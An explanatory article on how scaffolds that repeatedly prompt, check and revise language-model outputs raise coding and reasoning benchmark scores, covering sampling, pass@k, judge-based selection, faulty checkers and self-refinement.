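# Language models in feedback loops: how repeated prompting, checking and revision can lift a weaker model above a stronger one used once

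## One model call and a loop of calls

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, such as a question or a description of a programming task, and writes a response. One prompt and its response make up a single call, and for years researchers mostly scored models on single calls. A feedback loop calls the model repeatedly. An ordinary program around the model, called a scaffold (or harness), collects feedback on each response, such as a test result or an error message, and adds it to the next prompt. It keeps calling the model until an attempt passes or the budget runs out.

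The gains can be large. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2024) cited a coding benchmark on which the older GPT-3.5 in a loop outscored GPT-4 called once. He suggested that such workflows might bring more progress that year than the next generation of models. Coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now routinely run their models in loops.

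### What happens in a single call

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. The choice of tokens affects how many are needed to represent a text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, not the later product of the same name. The researchers added tokens for runs of spaces to its vocabulary and could then represent programs with about 30% fewer tokens.

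From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A response of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. If *s* is the prompt and *y* the response, the probability of the whole response is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s)$$

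Here $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has already written. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training produced, stay the same throughout.

The drawing step is called sampling, and it explains why two identical calls can give different answers. Two settings control it. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2, temperature 1 leaves those figures unchanged, temperature 0.5 turns them into about 0.94 and 0.06, and temperature 2 into about 0.67 and 0.33. Nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to cover a set share of the probability, 95% in the Codex experiments, and draws among those. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for one attempt per problem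 and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one of the hundred has to be right.

Everything the model can take into account in a call has to fit into its context window, which Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* likens to working memory. Many recent Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens. Instructions, earlier conversation, tool results, the model's reasoning and its response all count towards the limit. Filling the window is rarely a good idea because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

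The context window is also the only way to pass information from one call to the next. The model does not change between calls, so a fact from the first call reaches the second only if a person or a program copies it into the second prompt.

### Why an early mistake persists

A model cannot delete a token after sampling it, and every later token depends on that token. Ng compares the process to typing an essay from start to finish without a backspace key.

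Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then supported it with a false explanation. When shown those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The false explanations therefore came mainly from the wrong answer already being in the text, which made a justification the likely continuation, rather than from missing knowledge.

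*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims after a supported one (the rate fell from 74% to 29%), but each unsupported claim raised the chance of another by more. Hard topics could produce some of this pattern by making every claim in an answer less likely to be supported. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti counted only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out.

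Mistakes can also carry over between calls if earlier responses remain in the prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from simple arithmetic. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p* and nothing repairs a mistake, all *t* steps succeed with probability $p^t$, which falls to one half after about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small improvements in reliability are therefore valuable in long tasks, and so is anything that catches a mistake before the next step builds on it.

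Real models did worse than the formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words and asked them to keep a running total, with one new word per turn. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, were still free of errors. To find out why, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the totals in the conversation history with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of much larger models too. This is a problem for the many feedback loops that copy failed attempts into the next prompt. Removing old turns helped, as did letting the model reason before it answered. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every total in the history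 was wrong.

### Reasoning inside one call

Within a single call, current reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often change course along the way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) contrasts linear reasoning, which goes straight ahead, with backtracking reasoning, in which the model returns to earlier steps with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". A mistaken token stays in the context, but later tokens can contradict it, and the final answer can follow the correction.

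Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words to sum at once in the running-total task, and measured the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle four steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

More backtracking can help or hurt. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, it hurt on factual questions, where the models tended to do too much of it, and helped on arithmetic with altered rules, where they tended to do too little. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It treats a little self-correction as healthy and clusters of repeated reversals late in a trace as worrying.

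A model can reconsider its answer within a single call, so a fair test of a loop compares it with a model that has had the chance to do so. Claude Fable 5, for example, can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which leaves plenty of room for revision. But it cannot run a program it has written and look at the result within that call.

### The four parts of a loop

A loop has a proposer, a source of feedback, a memory and a rule for continuing or stopping. The proposer is the model that writes each attempt. The feedback might be an error message from a test runner, a page from a search engine, a person's comment or another model's opinion. The memory is whatever the scaffold carries into the next round, from the full history to a line of notes. The rule usually ends the loop on success or after a fixed number of rounds, but in some systems, called agents, the model decides what to do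 next.

In code, the whole thing is short:

```
notes = []
for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    prompt = task + notes
    attempt = model(prompt)                # proposer
    passed, message = run_tests(attempt)   # feedback
    if passed:
        return attempt                     # stop: success
    notes.append(attempt + message)        # memory
return attempt                             # stop: budget spent
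```

Only the fourth line calls a language model. The rest is ordinary code, and small edits to it produce quite different procedures. Removing the line that extends the notes makes every round start afresh, so the loop only samples repeatedly. Replacing `run_tests` with a second call to the model makes the model criticise its own work.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the scaffold more finely, into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. This division helps explain how changing the scaffold can raise performance while the model stays the same. An edit may change what goes into the prompt, what the model's output can trigger, or whether anything checks the result.

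### A leap-year bug

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year. The scaffold has three tests: 2023 should give 28, 2024 should give 29 and 1900 should give 28. In the first round the model writes:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after division by 4, so the function treats every fourth year as a leap year. It passes for 2023 and 2024. For 1900 it returns 29, and the test runner reports: "days_in_february(1900) returned 29, expected 28." The scaffold adds the program and this message to its notes and calls the model a second time. The new prompt holds the task, the failed program and the message, and the model now writes:

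```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 29
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

All three tests pass and the loop stops after two calls.

The message named only one year and two numbers. It did not state the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The model had to supply that rule, which it had presumably seen many times in training but had failed to use in its first attempt. The message made the model more likely to continue with the right rule.

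A half-correct repair would also have ended the loop after the second call. A version that treated every century year as an ordinary year would have passed all three tests, none of which covered 2000, and still been wrong about that year, which had 29 days in February.

### Benchmarks, tests and pass@1

For this reason, coding benchmarks often separate public tests, which the loop may run while it works, from hidden tests, which only the final grader runs. In the leap-year example, the three tests are public, and a careful examiner would keep a test for the year 2000 hidden.

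The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks that one attempt solves, where solving means passing every test in the final grade. Since sampling is random, evaluators often draw *n* attempts per task, count the *c* that pass and average *c*/*n* over the tasks. The related score pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each task as

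$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn from the *n*, include no correct one. They drew 200 attempts per task.

For a loop, pass@1 counts submissions, not the model calls behind them. A loop that calls the model thirty times and submits one program gets a pass@1 score, just as a model called once does. The two scores look alike in a table, even though the loop may have used thirty times as much compute.

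HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with Codex, is the oldest of the main benchmarks. It has 164 problems, each with the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because the public code that models train on already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Nearly all of the best models now score close to the top, so HumanEval no longer separates them, but much of the early evidence about loops comes from it.

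*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each was published, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. GPT-4o did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended, a sign that the data had included some of the older ones. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, with an average of 17 tests each. Each problem statement includes a few example tests, but further tests, hidden from the model, determine the grade. In the loop described in *Agents that Matter* (2026), several agents share one draft solution and may run the example tests as they work, but only the hidden tests determine pass@1.

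Jain and colleagues also included a self-repair task, which is the leap-year loop with a limit of two calls. The model writes a program. If the program is wrong, the model receives an error message or a failing test and gets one chance to fix it.

The dates now offer less protection than they did. *ODSA* (2026), a November study that samples problems from the benchmark, reports that the latest release ends with contests from April 2025. A model from late 2026 may well have trained on all of that release. The problems have also become easy for the best models. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counts 57 of 80 hard problems in that release as saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish frontier models. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard with 90.52% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

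*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on real software instead of short exercises, using 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a report and a codebase, on average 438,000 lines long, and must write a change that fixes the problem. The grader runs tests that failed before the original human fix, along with others that should keep passing. In the first experiments, a search program selected files and the model wrote its change in a single call. Claude 2, the best performer, solved 1.96% of the tasks. When the researchers raised the context limit from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the prompt included the right files more often, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%.

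Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue reports were vague or the tests rejected valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened a sample of the tasks, which left a set of 500. An agent can explore the code and write and run its own tests, but it cannot see or run the tests used to grade its fix.

SWE-bench Verified has also become a less reliable measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made success extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting the score.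 Claude Opus 5 nevertheless reached 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard by September 2026. That means it failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have passed some of those by guessing unstated requirements better, and it probably passed others by recalling published fixes.

Old benchmarks remain useful for comparing the same model with and without a loop, because having seen the questions before affects both runs. Comparing two different models is riskier, since one may have seen more of the questions than the other.

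### Where the extra ability comes from

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts each, at least one was correct for 70.2% of problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold that only retrieved files for it, and 28.3% with a later scaffold, CodeR.

Recent figures show that scaffolds still matter, though by smaller margins. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal loop whose only tool is a command line, and at 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. Both are loops, so the gap reflects the design of the loop and does not measure the benefit of a loop over a single call. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a significant rise in scores after an upgrade in February 2026, but the upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token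 limits together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

In none of these comparisons did anyone retrain the model between one score and the other. The weights were the same, so the difference has to come from somewhere else. There are several candidates, and more than one may be at work in the same loop:

- Repeated attempts give the model more draws, and an answer that turns up once in twenty tries becomes useful if something can pick it out.
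- Spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it, in which case a model can repair in a second call what it got wrong in the first.
- Feedback can bring in information that was in neither the prompt nor the weights, such as the behaviour of a program on a particular input.
- Stored plans and finished work let a scaffold split a long job into pieces that each fit into one call, sometimes with one model as manager and others as workers.
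- The scaffold may do part of the work itself by keeping the best of many candidates and directing further calls towards them.
- Some of the gain may come from an unequal comparison, in which the loop had more computing time, or more access to the tests, than the single call did.

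## Making many attempts and choosing one

In the simplest loop, the scaffold sends the same prompt several times, carrying nothing over between attempts, and submits one of the responses. This helps only if at least one response is correct and the scaffold picks a correct one.

### Coverage with independent attempts

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a task is correct. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

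$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time. The probability that ten attempts all fail is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.107, so the chance that at least one is correct is 89%. That chance is 67% with five attempts and 99% with twenty. A model that is right only 1% of the time needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance. The probability that at least one attempt is correct is the coverage of one task. Its average over a benchmark is pass@k, which the binomial formula in the previous section estimates when the success rate of a single attempt, *p*, is unknown.

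In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from language models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt, but wrote at least one correct program for 7.1% of them when given 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The best system then available solved 43% with one attempt.

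That 56% measures coverage, though, which counts a task as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests to pick out the right patch. Some passes may also have been luck, since 11.3% of the tasks had flaky tests, which can pass the same patch on one run and fail it on another. Leaving those tasks out gave similar results.

### Why real tasks gain less

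The formula works for one task with a known *p*. Applying it to a model's average benchmark score gives a number that is too high, because some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never right on the other half. Its average is still 20%, but ten attempts now cover 99% of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 50% instead of the 89% given by the simple formula. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the simple formula is an upper limit for any mix of tasks. The chance that all *k* attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, is a convex function of *p*, so its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average *p*. A benchmark reaches the limit only if all its tasks are equally hard for the model.

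The shortfall can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If it had that chance on every problem, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculated 61% from the model's success rate on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

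Differences in difficulty between problems account for the gap, not a tendency for attempts at the same problem to repeat each other's mistakes. Bay and Yearick checked for such repetition with five separate batches of 256 attempts per problem by a small Llama model. The success rate on a given problem varied between batches little more than it would by chance, so the attempts behaved like independent draws.

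It also slows further progress, because the easy problems are solved early and later attempts go mostly to problems with a tiny *p*. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of problems at least once with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000, so a hundred times as many attempts added 15.5 percentage points. Some problems are never solved. The Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

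Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B would have added 5 points on MATH if their failures had been independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of only 1.6 points.

Training can also reduce how much a model gains from repeated attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models. This training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage at 256 attempts. The trained model is right more often on problems it could already solve, but it stops solving some that it used to solve only rarely.

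### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no judge, because the scaffold simply submits the most common final answer. The correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If it comes up 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, the vote settles on the correct answer as attempts accumulate. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy on that problem approaches zero with more attempts, even though coverage approaches 100%.

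Bay and Yearick measured voting and coverage on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A small Llama model was right about 27% of the time with one attempt. Voting raised this to 45% but levelled off after about 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88% with 256 attempts. More than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model got right less than half the time, where the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to win.

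Trained scorers can stall in the same way. Brown and colleagues tried voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two on MATH. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage by 15.5 points, but the method that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41%. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%.

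Voting also requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so choosing among programs requires another method.

### Coverage and selection as separate problems

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study how much of the coverage an imperfect judge can turn into correct submissions. They first show that more attempts cannot solve the selection problem. For example, a task might have a hundred possible answers, only one of them wrong, and a model might propose each equally often. Nearly every attempt is then correct, but however many the scaffold collects, the attempts contain no information about which answer is wrong. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge with some information about the task.

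Their second, more encouraging result is that the judge can be weak. Suppose a judge shown one correct and one incorrect answer picks the correct one 60% of the time. The majority of 3 independent votes is then right 65% of the time, rising to 75% with 11 votes and 98% with 101.

The full procedure has two kinds of judge. Critics look at one attempt at a time and may reject it. Comparators look at two attempts and vote for the better one. The scaffold draws *k* attempts, puts each through *m* critic calls, throws out any that a critic rejects, and holds *r* votes on every remaining pair. It submits the attempt that wins the most pairings. The probability of submitting a wrong answer, or none, is at most

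$$(1-\alpha)^k + k^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

Here α is the minimum chance that an attempt is correct, β is the minimum chance that a critic call rejects a wrong attempt, and ½ + σ is the minimum chance that a comparator vote favours the correct attempt in a pair.

The first term is the chance that none of the *k* attempts is correct. The second term covers the case where at least one attempt is correct but a wrong one is chosen. A wrong attempt passes all *m* critics with probability at most $(1-\beta)^m$. It then beats a given correct attempt with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$, a standard bound on how often a majority of *r* independent votes is wrong. There are fewer than $k^2$ pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, so multiplying by $k^2$ allows for a mistake in any of them.

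With α = 0.2 and ten attempts, the first term is 0.107. If β = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and each attempt has five critics, reducing the second term to 0.049 takes 73 votes per pair. The bound requires far more votes than practical systems use because it adds up the worst case for every pair. It is mainly useful for showing the effect of each part of the budget. More attempts shrink the first term but enlarge the second, so a larger pool needs better judging.

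For a task with up to *L* steps, where the scaffold makes such a choice at each step, the bound becomes

$$L\left[B + R_k + k^2 e^{-\beta m - 2r\sigma^2}\right]$$

The formula includes the factor *L* because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. The chance of having no correct attempt now has two parts. $R_k$ is bad luck, which disappears as *k* grows. *B* is the blind spot, the cases in which the model has no chance of producing a correct attempt. Nothing in the formula reduces *B*. Extra attempts by the same model do not help in these cases, and even a perfect judge would have no correct attempt to choose.

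Two assumptions matter in practice. The first is that critics never reject a correct attempt. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also give a version of the bound without this assumption, which adds a term that grows with the number of critic calls. The second is that repeated votes on the same pair are independent, so a judge that is wrong once is no more likely to be wrong the next time.

### Eight attempts on SWE-bench Verified

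The main experiment used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt was a full run of a small scaffold that let the model explore and edit the code, so the baseline was already a loop. The experiment measured what making several attempts and choosing one added.

One run of GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. For 79.0% of the tasks, at least one of eight independent runs produced a correct patch. Sunkaraneni and colleagues then had the model judge its own patches without access to the hidden tests. The scaffold dropped any patch that got no positive verdict from five critic calls and compared the rest in pairs. The model saw each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the model chose it both times, since a model may favour whichever patch it sees first. The selected patches solved 76.4% of the tasks.

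The 67.0% comes from a separate run. Picking one of the eight patches at random would have solved 68.4%, so judging the same patches added 8.0 points, about three quarters of what a perfect judge would have added.

Most of that gain was cheap:

| How the scaffold chose among eight patches | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| One vote per pair | $0.97 | 75.5% |
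| Three votes per pair | $1.10 | 76.2% |
| Five critic calls per patch and three votes per pair | $1.25 | 76.4% |
| Fifteen votes per pair | $1.85 | 75.9% |

The eight runs account for $0.90 of each figure. A single run costs about $0.11, so the loop cost roughly ten times as much for its extra points. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, reportedly reached the same 76.4% with one run per task at $1.05, although the test conditions differed.

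Doubling the number of runs from eight to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Of the 118 tasks that the system failed, 105 (89%) had no correct patch among the eight runs, so a better judge could have solved at most 13 more. The model may have solved some of the 105, because many of the benchmark's hardest tasks have flawed tests, as the previous section described, and these can reject valid patches.

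### When judging adds nothing or does harm

The same method did much worse with some other models and tasks. With eight patches per task from Gemma-4-31B, coverage was 74.8%, but the patches the comparators chose solved only 61.0% of tasks. A random pick solved 56.0%, and choosing the shortest patch solved 62.8%. Choosing the shortest patch is also unreliable, because on patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it solved only 29.4%, compared with 53.8% for a random pick.

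On CommonGen, where the model must write text that includes a list of concepts, selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The comparators' preferences did not match the scoring rule, so they systematically moved the choice away from correct answers. More votes would not fix this, because repetition strengthens whatever preference the comparators have.

A judge can also waste tokens when a program could check the answers instead. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the first attempt succeeded 59.5% of the time, and the full panel of judges raised this to 99.0%. A program that checks whether a plan is valid did equally well on the same attempts. Generating the plans and checking them with the program took 18 million tokens, compared with 114 million with the judges.

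Giving the judge more information is often more useful than giving it more votes. With a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, comparators that saw only the patches had an edge σ of 0.04, barely better than chance. When they could also look at the code repository, σ rose to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Coverage was 79.2% in both cases.

In the table above, fifteen votes per pair did no better than three, which suggests that extra votes soon stop helping. This is probably because the votes are not independent. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500 and found that at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine votes instead of a single vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final score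 hardly changed.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes were less uniform. With nine votes, the judges accepted wrong answers a quarter less often, which added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from. A small trial on questions with known answers is therefore the only reliable way to find out whether more judging will help.

### The ceiling set by a faulty checker

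For code, the natural way to choose among attempts is to run a set of tests. Tests show the repetition problem most clearly. A wrong program that passes a test once will normally pass it every time, so rerunning the test provides no new information.

Take the model that is right 20% of the time and give it a checker that accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 80 wrong attempts, 8 pass. A scaffold that resamples until the checker accepts something will submit one of these 28, and it will be correct with probability

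$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.2}{0.28} \approx 71\%$$

No budget gets past this figure. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they do not change the mix of correct and wrong answers among those that do. Iyengar gives the exact probability of a correct submission after at most *k* attempts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the probability is $\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$. In the example, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.28:

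| Attempts allowed | A correct answer is among them | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |

At first the checker is nearly as good as a perfect one, but by twenty attempts it is 28 points behind. To raise the ceiling to 95%, it would have to accept at most 1.3% of wrong answers.

The ceiling is lower for harder tasks. With the same checker, it is 34% for a task that the model gets right 5% of the time and 91% for one that it gets right half the time. This helps explain why accuracy drops so quickly as the checker makes more errors in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which used a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model was right 20.9% of the time with one attempt and 77.2% with 32 attempts and a perfect checker. Flipping 10% of the checker's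 verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. Majority voting, which needs no checker, reached 45.5%.

A checker that rejects correct answers does less lasting damage, because another attempt may get through, but it can still hurt when there are few attempts. Iyengar found that filtering a single run of one coding agent through a language-model judge lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected correct patches, and there were no other attempts to replace them.

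### When a weaker model cannot catch up

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) applies this reasoning to comparing weak and strong models. If a strong model's accuracy with one attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among its accepted answers, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling. In the example, the weaker model cannot exceed 71%, so a stronger model that is right 75% of the time stays ahead even if the weaker model's attempts are free.

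To see whether this happens in practice, they used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and graded the accepted programs with HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. An older model wrote:

```
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` cuts off decimals, so 2.5 comes back as 2. The program still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. It passed by accident, which is a separate problem from deliberately gaming a test.

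Accepted programs from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The models are old, but the argument applies to newer ones too wherever the checker accepts some wrong answers. It does not apply where the checker accepts none, as with formal proofs in a proof checker such as Lean.

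Iyengar's figures from the same benchmark are compatible with this finding, though they seem to contradict it, because they use a different denominator. Wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, while wrong programs by GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more easily, but it makes far fewer of them. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 97% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong answers pass. A checker's error rate must therefore be remeasured whenever the model changes.

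The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing for submitting none, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computing time was treated as free. Easy tasks yield a passing program within the first few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The effect was strong for Llama-3.1-70B and much milder for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

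With the same penalty, the model with the 71% ceiling should make no attempts. Each accepted answer earns one point with probability 0.71 and loses four with probability 0.29, an average loss of about 0.43 points.

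## Revising an answer without new information

A loop can show the model its own draft and ask for a better one, whereas voting and judging leave each attempt unchanged. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a test result or a person's comment. The second call adds only the draft and more computing time. Revision can still help if mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid.

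### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts: one to write a draft, one to give specific feedback on what to change and how, and one to write a new version based on that feedback. The scaffold repeats the last two steps up to four times and keeps all earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one. The model identifies this as slow in its feedback and suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the next version uses.

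The researchers tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the GPT-4 results were:

| Task | Measure | One call | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 required concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a program | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school maths | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

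The conversation scores add up to 100% because they are shares of a head-to-head comparison, in which two equally good methods would each score 50%. GPT-4 judged the replies, including its own. People also compared a sample of the outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and Madaan and colleagues report correlations of 68% to 82% between these human preferences and GPT-4's. People also preferred the refined outputs to four separate ChatGPT drafts, so the gains did not come only from generating more drafts.

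Maths scores hardly improved because the model rarely noticed its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions. When an outside source revealed whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The researchers also read 35 failed revisions of programs and maths solutions. In 94% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place or suggested a bad fix, and in the other 6% the model carried out good feedback badly.

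### Stopping when the answer is right

Researchers also reported large gains on reasoning tasks from other early loops. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that two of these loops, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. A user who already had that answer would not need the model. Stopping this way also prevents the loop from making a correct answer wrong, because it never revises a correct answer.

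Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this help. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems from the previous section, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and task | One call | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
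| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

All of the gains became losses. The earlier gain on CommonSenseQA was also not good evidence of reasoning. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, guessing two of the other four at random would find the correct one half the time. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as revision did.

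They criticized Self-Refine because, in the task with required concepts, the requirements were clearer in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt. With a clearer first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising with Self-Refine's prompts lowered the score to 75.1% while using seven calls.

### Gains and losses in 29 models

The models in those experiments are now old. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested one round of revision on 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. The tasks included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

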